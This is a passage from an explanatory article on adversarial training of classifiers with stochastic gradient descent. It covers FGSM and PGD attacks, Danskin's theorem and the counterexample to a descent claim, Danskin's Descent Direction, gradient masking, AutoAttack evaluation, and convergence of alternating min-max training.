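# Why adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent is sensitive to how its min-max objective is optimised

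## What does adversarial training ask stochastic gradient descent to solve?

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models, above all image classifiers, more resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs. The developer alters each training input to raise the model's error, then trains the model on the altered version. The method dates from the mid-2010s, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, report that researchers still widely regard it as the de facto approach to robustness. The underlying optimisation problem is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Developers usually approximate this problem and run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary algorithm for training neural networks, on the approximation. The robustness they get depends a good deal on how they make the approximation.

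### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier uses weights θ to turn an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a score for each possible class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, so anyone who knows the weights can hold them fixed and adjust the photograph's pixels to raise the loss.

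An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph by adjusting each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Random noise of the same size usually affects the model far less, because its effects on the score tend to cancel out.

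To claim that a model is robust, we must specify what the attacker may do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this the attack model and write it as a set S of allowed perturbations δ. The most common choice lets the attacker change every pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. For small colour images, ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Other attack models limit the Euclidean length of δ, or the sum of the absolute changes, which leads to attacks that alter a few pixels visibly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the measure of perturbation size and the limit on it as part of the definition of robustness, so a model can be robust under one attack model and fragile under another.

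### The objective

Standard training looks for weights with a low average loss on data drawn from some distribution:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds, for one input and fixed weights, the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that maximum loss. Solving the inner problem exactly for every input would leave a function of the weights alone, the worst-case loss. Because the maximisation is inside the minimisation, the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights and may choose a different δ for every input.

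Mądry and colleagues valued this formulation for its guarantee that, when the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no perturbation in S can fool the model on that input, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum of the loss, which the training procedure never computes for a deep network.

### Two ways to approximate the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It replaces the loss near x by a straight-line approximation:

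L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

Each term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε. The attack is therefore

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

and costs one gradient computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection back into the budget. With a per-pixel limit, it clips every pixel to the range from x − ε to x + ε. Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point inside that range. PGD with a single step of size ε from the original input is FGSM. Cevher (2023) points out in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* that the name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate, since the method increases the loss and most practitioners use only the signs of the gradient.

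Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether random noise could replace the attack in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced this to 17.9%.

### The training loop

One iteration of adversarial training, with K examples in the minibatch and a learning rate η, runs as follows.

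1. Draw a minibatch of inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ.
2. Hold the weights at θₜ and attack each input, for instance with seven steps of PGD, to obtain a perturbation δᵢ.
3. Compute the average gradient (1/K) Σ ∇_θ L(θₜ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), treating every δᵢ as a constant.
4. Move the weights by −η times that gradient to get θₜ₊₁, then return to the first line and compute new attacks.

Every line involves an approximation. A minibatch stands in for the whole distribution, as in any use of SGD. The attack on line 2 finds a perturbation that raises the loss, but not necessarily the worst one. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, observe that practitioners generally stop this search early, and warn that a substantially suboptimal attack can give a misleading weight update. Practitioners stop early to save computation. Seven PGD steps need seven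 gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so an iteration takes roughly eight times the work of standard training.

Line 3 leaves out the worst perturbation's dependence on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies this shortcut under conditions that deep networks do not fully meet. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a related limit in their own method, FGSM. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so gradient descent on FGSM examples cannot account for how the attack changes with the weights. They tried smoother attacks that allow gradient descent to account for this change, but got weaker results. Line 4 then takes a step of finite size, using a gradient from an attack computed for the weights before the step.

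### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the second and third approximations disappear. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the model predicts the sign of w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows, so the attacker maximises the loss by making the margin as small as the budget allows.

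A perturbation δ changes the margin by Σ y wᵢδᵢ. Each δᵢ appears in one term only, which means the attacker can choose it without regard to the others. The best choice is δᵢ = −yε · sign(wᵢ), and it makes the term equal to −ε|wᵢ|. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·x) − ε Σ|wᵢ|

Let w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and ε = 0.2. The original margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The worst perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2), which moves the input to (0.8, 0.7) and the margin to 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. The formula gives the same margin, 1.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.9. The loss rises from about 0.20 to 0.34, and the model still classifies the input correctly. The margin would reach zero at ε = 0.5.

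With this formula in place of the inner maximum, the objective becomes

min over w of E[ ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε Σ|wᵢ|)) ]

and SGD faces a single convex minimisation. FGSM is exact here, since it produces the same δ. Other attack models change only the way one measures the weights. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the general theorem: for any convex loss, the worst perturbation shifts the linear prediction by ε times the dual norm of the weights. That norm is the sum of absolute values for a per-pixel budget, and the ordinary Euclidean length for a Euclidean one.

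The term ε Σ|wᵢ| also shows why tiny changes to the input can do so much damage. If the weights have average size m and the input has n numbers, the margin falls by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so an ε of 8/255 can shift the score by about 96 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

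### Why deep networks have no such formula

The derivation relied on a change in one pixel having the same effect whatever happens to the others. In a deep network, however, the gradient changes with the input. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the scores are linear functions of the input within each one. If every perturbation within the budget kept an image in the same region, the linear calculation would carry over to the difference between any two class scores. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that the networks were markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones.

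The loss, as a function of δ, can then have many separate peaks, and a gradient search may stop at one that is not the highest. Mądry and colleagues defended PGD by arguing that runs from different starting points end at very similar losses, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* names two alternatives to gradient search: exact combinatorial optimisation, and convex relaxation, which yields a provable upper bound on the inner maximum. Exact methods work only for small networks of certain kinds. Gradient search is fast enough to repeat for every minibatch, but it gives a lower bound. The loss that SGD reduces can therefore fall either because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding the perturbations that still fool it.

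### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack perturbs them. The choice of attack matters because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy under a perfect one.

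The gap between the two can be very large when a model has masked gradients, meaning that its gradients with respect to the input mislead the attack. The model then looks robust under weak attacks when it isn't. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They also listed signs of masking, including a one-step attack that beats a normally stronger multi-step attack, an attack without access to the model's gradients that beats one with access, and an attack that fails on some inputs even with perturbations of unlimited size. Adversarial training with PGD passed these tests, and Athalye and colleagues judged that it did not depend on masking. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022),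 in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the tests miss some cases.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack as a standard test that leaves the evaluator nothing to tune. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, maximising cross-entropy, the usual training loss;
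- the same search with a different loss, which does not change when all the model's scores grow by a common factor;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. By 2022 a public leaderboard, RobustBench, was scoring more than 120 defences with AutoAttack. AutoAttack still only approximates the inner maximum. When Liang and colleagues let two of its component attacks run longer on a sample of images,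 the attacks often found their best result after AutoAttack's default stopping point.

### The 2017 result on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues established multi-step adversarial training with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. They used a wide residual network, a standard image architecture with enlarged layers, which reached 95.2% clean accuracy under standard training. For adversarial training, they generated attacks using PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They then tested the adversarially trained network with attacks of increasing strength.

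| Attack at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the images under the strongest of these attacks. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory", and later models have done much better. Their reported robust accuracy has held up better than most from its period. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the network that Mądry and colleagues had released and measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy.

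## Does a gradient step on an adversarial example lower the worst-case loss?

Because the training loop holds each perturbation fixed, a step that lowers the loss on one adversarial example can raise it on another. Mądry and colleagues offered a proof that the step still lowers the worst-case loss if the attack has found a true maximum. This was generally accepted until *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample.

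### Danskin's theorem

For one input x with label y, write the worst-case loss as

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Danskin's theorem (1966) describes how such a maximum changes with the weights θ. It assumes that the set S of allowed perturbations δ is closed and bounded, as it is under a per-pixel budget. It also assumes that the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ in S, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together.

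Several perturbations may reach the maximum, so let S*(θ) be the set of all of them. The directional derivative φ′(θ; d) is the rate at which φ changes as the weights start to move from θ in the direction d. According to the theorem,

φ′(θ; d) = max over δ in S*(θ) of d · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

When two perturbations tie for the highest loss, moving the weights along d changes each loss at its own rate, d · ∇_θ L, and the maximum changes at the larger of the two rates. Perturbations very close to a maximiser have nearly the same rate as the maximiser, because the gradient is continuous. All other perturbations start with losses too far below the maximum to reach it over a short move.

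If there is only one maximiser δ*, the formula becomes d · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y) for every direction d. The worst-case loss then has an ordinary gradient, which the training loop computes. The attacker gains by adjusting δ after the weights move, but for a small move this gain is negligible compared with the direct effect of the new weights.

This holds for the linear classifier from the previous section, with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and ε = 0.2. Differentiating its worst-case margin, w·x − ε Σ|wᵢ|, with respect to w gives x − ε · sign(w) = (0.8, 0.7). The training loop fixes the worst perturbation, δ = (−0.2, +0.2), and differentiates w·(x + δ), which gives the same gradient, x + δ = (0.8, 0.7). *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) proves that the two gradients agree for linear classifiers under a Euclidean budget, except at w = 0, where every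 perturbation gives the same loss.

### The error in Corollary A.2

In Corollary A.2 of their paper, Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger statement from Danskin's theorem. They concluded that if the weight gradient h at any maximiser δ̄ is not zero, then −h is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ.

Their proof applies the theorem in the direction +h. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the largest inner product is at least h · h, which is positive, so the worst-case loss rises along +h. They inferred that it must fall along −h. That would follow if φ had an ordinary gradient, but in general the directional derivative along +h does not determine the one along −h. Where there is more than one maximiser, φ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

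By the theorem, the directional derivative of φ along −h is the largest value of −h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y) over all the maximisers. The chosen δ̄ contributes −h · h, which is negative, but φ still rises if even one other maximiser has a gradient whose inner product with h is negative. The step therefore lowers the worst-case loss only when h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser.

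Cevher, a co-author of the 2023 paper, uses a model with one weight, θ, to teach the error. Let the loss be θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1. The attacker picks δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when it is negative, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ maximises the loss. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient is then 1, so a step with learning rate η moves the weight to −η and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η. A smaller learning rate reduces this rise but does not eliminate it.

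### A tie where descent is possible

Since θ = 0 already minimises |θ|, no step could have helped. One might hope that the corollary fails only where there is nothing left to gain, but two weights are enough to rule this out. Suppose that perturbations A and B tie at θ = (0, 0), and that near this point, relative to their common value there, their losses are

A: θ₁ + 2θ₂

B: θ₁ − θ₂

The gradients are (1, 2) for A and (1, −1) for B, and their inner product is 1 − 2 = −1. The table gives the losses after one step.

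| Step from (0, 0) | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient, to (−η, −2η) | −5η | +η | +η |
| Against B's gradient, to (−η, +η) | +η | −2η | +η |
| Along (−1, 0), to (−η, 0) | −η | −η | −η |

Training on A alone greatly lowers A's loss but raises B's, so the attacker switches to B. Training on B alone fails in the same way. A step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers both losses, but SGD would not step in that direction when training on either adversarial example.

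### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy that combines several maximisers, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). For each input it runs PGD from M different starting points, which gives M perturbations. It then computes a weight gradient g₁, …, g_M for each of them and looks for the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length:

v = Σ aₘgₘ, with every aₘ ≥ 0 and Σ aₘ = 1, chosen to minimise ‖v‖

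The weights then move along −v/‖v‖. In the example above, the weighted averages of the two gradients have the form (1, 3a − 1), where a is A's share. The shortest is (1, 0), at a = 1/3, so DDi moves the weights along (−1, 0).

The shortest average works because its inner product with each gₘ is at least ‖v‖². If some gₘ had a smaller one, shifting a little weight towards it would shorten the average further. A small step along −v therefore lowers the loss under all M perturbations. When v is zero, as it is for |θ| at its minimum, no direction lowers all the losses. A step against the plain average may not lower them all either. If A's gradient were (1, 5), the plain average with B's would be (1, 2), and a step against that would raise B's loss.

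The guarantee covers only the perturbations that PGD has found, and finding them takes a lot of computation. Three runs of seven-step PGD, each with its own weight gradient, take about 24 gradient computations per iteration, compared with eight for ordinary PGD training. Minibatches add a further approximation, because with K inputs and M perturbations each, there are Mᴷ ways to choose one perturbation per input, and DDi computes a gradient for only M of them.

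Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR-10. Their networks had no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's output by its average and spread over the minibatch. They also used smooth activation functions instead of the usual ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both choices bring the network closer to Danskin's assumptions. Robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable.

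PGD training still did better than DDi on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which are much closer to what developers use. Latorre and colleagues reported this as a limitation that current theory could not explain. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, present an experiment that restores batch normalisation, ReLU and momentum, which the theory does not cover. The slides half-jokingly suggest that "Graduate Student Descent", or tuning by hand, might improve DDi. In a lecture the same year as the paper, Cevher told students that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

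*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), by Raina, Tan and colleagues, again including Cevher, gives another reason for caution, from a later test on text. They used DDi to train DeBERTa, a language-processing network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They ran PGD on the vectors that represent the words. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, the DDi model kept 56.5% accuracy, against 17.8% for a model with standard training.

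Most of this gain came from gradient masking. The DDi model gave its predicted class an average probability of 99.97%, so the attack measured almost no change in probability when it replaced a word. Raina and colleagues divided the model's scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any prediction. They searched for adversarial examples on this altered model, and when they tried them on the original, its accuracy fell to 18.4%.

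Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the division by ‖v‖. When they removed the division, average confidence returned to about 97%. When they added it to ordinary PGD training, which combines no maximisers, they got the same illusion, with accuracy under TextFooler falling from 58.0% before the correction to 17.7% after it. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as a model grows confident, and dividing by their length undoes that shrinkage.

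They also varied the number of PGD steps and the number of perturbations, and measured accuracy under another word-replacing attack after the correction. With three perturbations, going from three PGD steps to seven raised accuracy from 23.1% to 31.2%. Going from three perturbations to five, still with seven steps, lowered it to 29.9%. In this test, taking more PGD steps to find each maximum helped more than combining more maxima.

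### How often perturbations tie

Exact ties with conflicting gradients are rare in the sense that they occur only on a set of weights with zero volume. Under Danskin's assumptions, the worst-case loss near any given weights changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights. Rademacher's theorem implies that such a function has an ordinary gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Wherever the worst-case loss has a gradient, all the maximisers must share the same weight gradient, because otherwise the formula for φ′ would give a kink. Corollary A.2 is therefore true for almost every choice of weights.

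However, training chooses weights by reducing the highest loss, which tends to bring that loss level with the next highest and so moves the weights towards ties. For example, the function |θ| has its only tie at its minimum. Under a per-pixel budget, a linear classifier has a tie whenever a weight is exactly zero, and the term ε Σ|wᵢ| in its objective pushes weights towards zero.

Near-ties seem to be normal in deep networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from as many as 100,000 starting points per image. The runs ended at similar losses, but the perturbations they found were about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90 degrees. Cevher presents a similar measurement and concludes that optimised perturbations are "typically not unique". So the evidence that Mądry and colleagues used to defend PGD as an attack also points to the situation in which their corollary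 can fail.

These distances do not establish that the corollary fails often, because they are between perturbed images, and the corollary fails only when the weight gradients conflict. Two quite different perturbations may push an image towards the same wrong class and require similar corrections to the weights.

Near-ties matter because SGD takes steps of finite size. If the earlier example starts at (0, 0.01) instead, A has a loss of 0.02 and B has a loss of −0.01. A is now the only maximiser, so its gradient is the true gradient of the worst-case loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient descent step on A lowers the worst-case loss from 0.02 to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's loss falls to −0.48, but B's rises to 0.09, so the worst-case loss more than quadruples. In general, from a starting point (0, s) with s > 0, the step lowers the worst-case loss only if the learning rate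 η is below 3s, and this limit approaches zero as the two losses approach a tie.

A safe learning rate does exist when the loss, as a function of the perturbation, has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least μ. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) relies on a 2018 result by Sinha and colleagues for this case. The gradient of the worst-case loss then changes by at most L times the change in the weights, where

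L = L_θθ + L_θδ L_δθ / μ

The first term, L_θθ, limits how fast the weight gradient changes when δ is fixed. The fraction accounts for the attacker's response. A change in the weights moves the peak by at most L_δθ/μ times the size of the change, and L_θδ limits how much that movement changes the weight gradient. A full gradient step with a learning rate below 2/L lowers the worst-case loss. As the peak flattens and μ approaches zero, this limit on the learning rate also approaches zero. Deep networks do not satisfy the condition. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips along the straight line between two maxima, which would not happen if it had a single peak.

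But a sequence of steps can still lower the worst-case loss even if one of them raises it. If the first step from the exact tie at (0, 0) trains against A, the worst-case loss rises to η, and an accurate attack then returns B. Two steps against B's gradient take the weights to (−2η, −η) and then to (−3η, 0), where both losses equal −3η. Three steps along (−1, 0) would have reached the same point. The separate steps add up to the combination that DDi computes, without the need to find A and B at the same time.

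Averaging over a minibatch can have a similar effect within a single step. Suppose the attack returns A for this image, and a second image in the minibatch has a gradient of (3, 0). The average gradient is (2, 1), and a step against it leaves A at −4η and B at −η, so the worst-case loss on the first image falls. Both calculations are consistent with Cevher's remark to students, but neither proves that conflicts cancel in a real network.

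### Kinks and imperfect attacks

Real networks also break the theorem's other assumptions. ReLU has a kink at zero. Max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has one whenever two of those values are equal. The weight gradient jumps at these points. Mądry and colleagues argued that the points form a set of zero volume and that training will never land on one.

This is reasonable for points that weren't chosen by an attack, but an attack searches for maxima, and a maximum can lie exactly on a kink. Take the loss 1 − |θ − δ|, where θ is the weight, δ is the perturbation, and θ is within the attacker's budget. The loss is highest at the kink, δ = θ, where it is always 1, so the gradient of the worst-case loss is zero. But an attack that stops slightly above θ gives a weight gradient of +1, and one that stops slightly below gives −1. The gradient is still off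 by 1 however close the attack comes to the maximum.

Imperfect attacks also weaken the argument that ties are rare. Suppose PGD returns B at the point (0, 0.01) in the earlier example, where B's loss is 0.03 below the maximum. A step against B's gradient raises A's loss from 0.02 to 0.02 + η, so the worst-case loss rises at every learning rate. This can happen anywhere in a region around the tie that has positive volume, so training can enter it without landing exactly on a tie.

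Because PGD finds only local maxima, Mądry and colleagues proposed applying the theorem to a smaller set S′, within which the local maximum PGD finds is the highest point. If it is the only maximiser in S′, a small enough gradient step lowers the worst-case loss over S′. But the perturbations that threaten the model may lie in the rest of S, where this argument doesn't show that the step lowers the loss.

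In the end, they relied on experiments. Their networks' loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. Large steps that had been carrying the weights back and forth across near-ties would produce such drops, but the drops are weak evidence for this because they are also common in standard training, which has no attacker.

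## Does alternating between attack and weight update converge?

A training run can lower the worst-case loss overall even if some weight updates raise it. Whether the run succeeds depends on how the attacks and weights respond to each other over many rounds. Theorists study this as a game between a trainer, who wants a low loss, and an attacker, who wants a high one. In some very simple games, the two players cycle forever without converging. The outcome depends heavily on how far the trainer moves before the attacker can respond.

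### Equilibrium and sequential solution

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, here weights and a perturbation, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In a sequential solution, the trainer moves first and the attacker responds, so the trainer picks the weights with the lowest worst-case loss. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that adversarial training is a sequential game, although much of the theory concerns finding Nash equilibria. The order of play makes no difference if the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation, but a deep network's loss is neither.

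Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a small example of a game with no equilibrium. The loss is (θ − δ)², where the weight θ and the perturbation δ both lie between 0 and 1. The trainer lowers the loss by moving θ towards δ, and the attacker raises it by moving δ away from θ, so one of them can always gain by moving. The sequential problem, in which the trainer chooses θ first, does have a solution. The attacker then picks the end of the interval further from θ, so the trainer does best at θ = 1/2, where the worst-case loss is 1/4.

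Suppose the trainer fits θ fully to each attack. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the trainer moves to θ = 1. The attacker then picks δ = 0, the trainer moves to θ = 0, and the cycle repeats. The worst-case loss after every update is 1, its maximum. Small gradient steps work much better. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a new attack before each step, θ moves from 0.6 to 0.54, 0.486 and 0.537, and then stays close to 1/2 with a worst-case loss below 0.3.

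Jin and colleagues prove that a sequential solution exists whenever the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. But an equilibrium may not exist, even locally. Their example is sin(θ + δ). Wherever both of its gradients vanish, the function is at a maximum in both variables or a minimum in both, so one player can always gain by moving.

### Circling around an equilibrium

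Gradient steps can fail even when an equilibrium exists. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, illustrate this with the loss θδ, often written f(x, y) = xy, with no limit on either variable. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players take a gradient step at the same time, the updates are

θ ← θ − ηδ and δ ← δ + ηθ

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (θ − ηδ)² + (δ + ηθ)², which equals (1 + η²)(θ² + δ²). Each step is at right angles to the line to the equilibrium, so it always ends further away. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance itself has grown by a factor of about 1.64.

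If the players take turns, so that the attacker's step uses the new θ, the quantity θ² + δ² − ηθδ never changes. The pair (θ, δ) therefore stays on an ellipse around the solution and never reaches it. Gidel and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is to average all the positions visited. The other is extrapolation, in which each player computes a gradient at a trial point one step ahead and then applies it from the current position. The table gives the results for a start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1.

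| Method | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating steps | 1.02 |
| Average of the alternating positions | 0.19 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |

In bilinear games, where the loss is linear in each player's choice, the average of the positions reached by alternating updates approaches the solution at a rate of about 1/T over T steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves this rate when an equilibrium lies in the interior of the allowed set.

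Ordinary PGD training differs from this game because it limits the size of the perturbation and searches for a new one for every minibatch. If δ must stay between −1 and 1 and the attack always finds the worst δ in that range, the worst-case loss is |θ|, as in Cevher's example. Gradient descent then brings θ to within about one step of zero, and a shrinking learning rate brings it closer still. Free adversarial training, which takes less computation and carries perturbations over from one weight update to the next, is closer to the game that Gidel and colleagues analysed.

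### A linear classifier that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternation can fail for a linear classifier, even with a perfect attack. In their game, the inputs have labels y = +1 or −1, and feature xᵢ has the average value yμᵢ in class y. The features are independent of each other once the label is fixed. The trainer wants to minimise

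E[ max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. The second penalises large weights. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its average in each class to zero or past it. A feature with a larger |μᵢ| is robust. The definition depends only on averages, so an attacker may still be able to make a robust feature look almost the same in both classes.

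In each round, the attacker first finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, which for a linear classifier is −yε · sign(wᵢ) on each feature i. The trainer then holds this perturbation fixed and finds the best weights against it.

If a non-robust feature with μᵢ = 0.01 has a positive weight, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.02 lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1, which makes its average there −0.01. The feature is now negatively correlated with the label, so the trainer gives it a negative weight. The attacker then raises the feature's original value by 0.02 instead, its average becomes 0.03, and the trainer makes the weight positive again.

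The general proof shows that a positive weight cannot be optimal when the attacked feature has a negative average in class +1 and a positive one in class −1. With a positive weight, such a feature reduces the margin on average. Because the features are independent and the hinge loss is convex, setting the weight to zero cannot raise the expected loss, and it lowers the penalty. A nonzero weight on a non-robust feature therefore changes sign or becomes zero in the next round.

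This alone would allow the weights to shrink towards zero and settle there. Balcan and colleagues rule that out for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weakly informative non-robust features. If there are enough non-robust features and λ is large enough, these features always account for at least a fixed share of the total squared weight, and that total stays above a positive constant. Because the weights keep changing sign without shrinking to zero, they cannot converge.

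### The robust equilibrium

The same game has an equilibrium with a robust classifier. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full budget but shifts each non-robust feature by only −yμᵢ, which makes that feature's average zero in both classes. The non-robust feature then gives the trainer no useful information, so its best weight is zero. At zero weight, perturbing the feature has no effect on the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change the perturbation. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium gives this same classifier, with zero weight on all the non-robust features.

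This depends on the attacker shifting the feature by less than the full ε. A full shift would make the feature informative again, with its sign reversed, and the trainer would start using it.

Minimising the worst-case loss directly leads to the same classifier. Balcan and colleagues put the formula for the worst perturbation into the objective, which becomes

min over w of E[ max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

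This is called optimal adversarial training. A non-robust feature adds at most |wᵢ||μᵢ| to the average margin, while the attack subtracts ε|wᵢ|, so using it never helps. The objective itself has a robust solution, so the failure to converge comes from fitting the weights fully to a fixed attack.

The comparison of the two procedures used synthetic data with 2,000 features. The robust feature matched the class label 70% of the time. Each of the other features had a mean of 0.01 in class +1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.02. In class +1, the sum of the non-robust features has a mean of about 20 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it identifies the class almost perfectly on clean data. But the attacker can shift that sum by 40, which reverses its sign.

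| Training procedure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating between attack and refitting | 100% | 0% |
| Formula for the attack in the objective | 70% | 70% |

The robust accuracies do not depend on the strength of a test attack, because Balcan and colleagues could calculate each input's distance from the linear decision boundary. The weights from alternating training kept changing from round to round, although λ was only 0.01, well below the value the non-convergence theorem requires. Clean accuracy was high because the positive weights were larger than the negative ones. They were probably larger because the trainer fits positive weights to attacked features averaging 0.03, and negative weights to features averaging only −0.01.

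### One weight step per attack

In a second experiment, Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a budget of 64/255 and five weight steps per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 20% with alternating training and around 80% with the formula in the objective. Alternating training also changed the weights nearly three times as much per round.

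They then varied the number of weight steps. With one step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as training with the formula. Compared with one step, taking two steps against the same attack lowered its robust accuracy by 10%, and taking three lowered it by almost 20%. Extra steps slightly increased robust accuracy for training with the formula.

Balcan and colleagues called the one-step result surprising, but it follows from Danskin's theorem. The first step after each attack is the same in both procedures, except where a weight is exactly zero. Afterwards they separate. If sᵢ is the sign that weight i had when the attacker chose the perturbation, the margin under the old attack and the true worst-case margin are

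old attack: y(w·x) − ε Σ sᵢwᵢ

worst case: y(w·x) − ε Σ|wᵢ|

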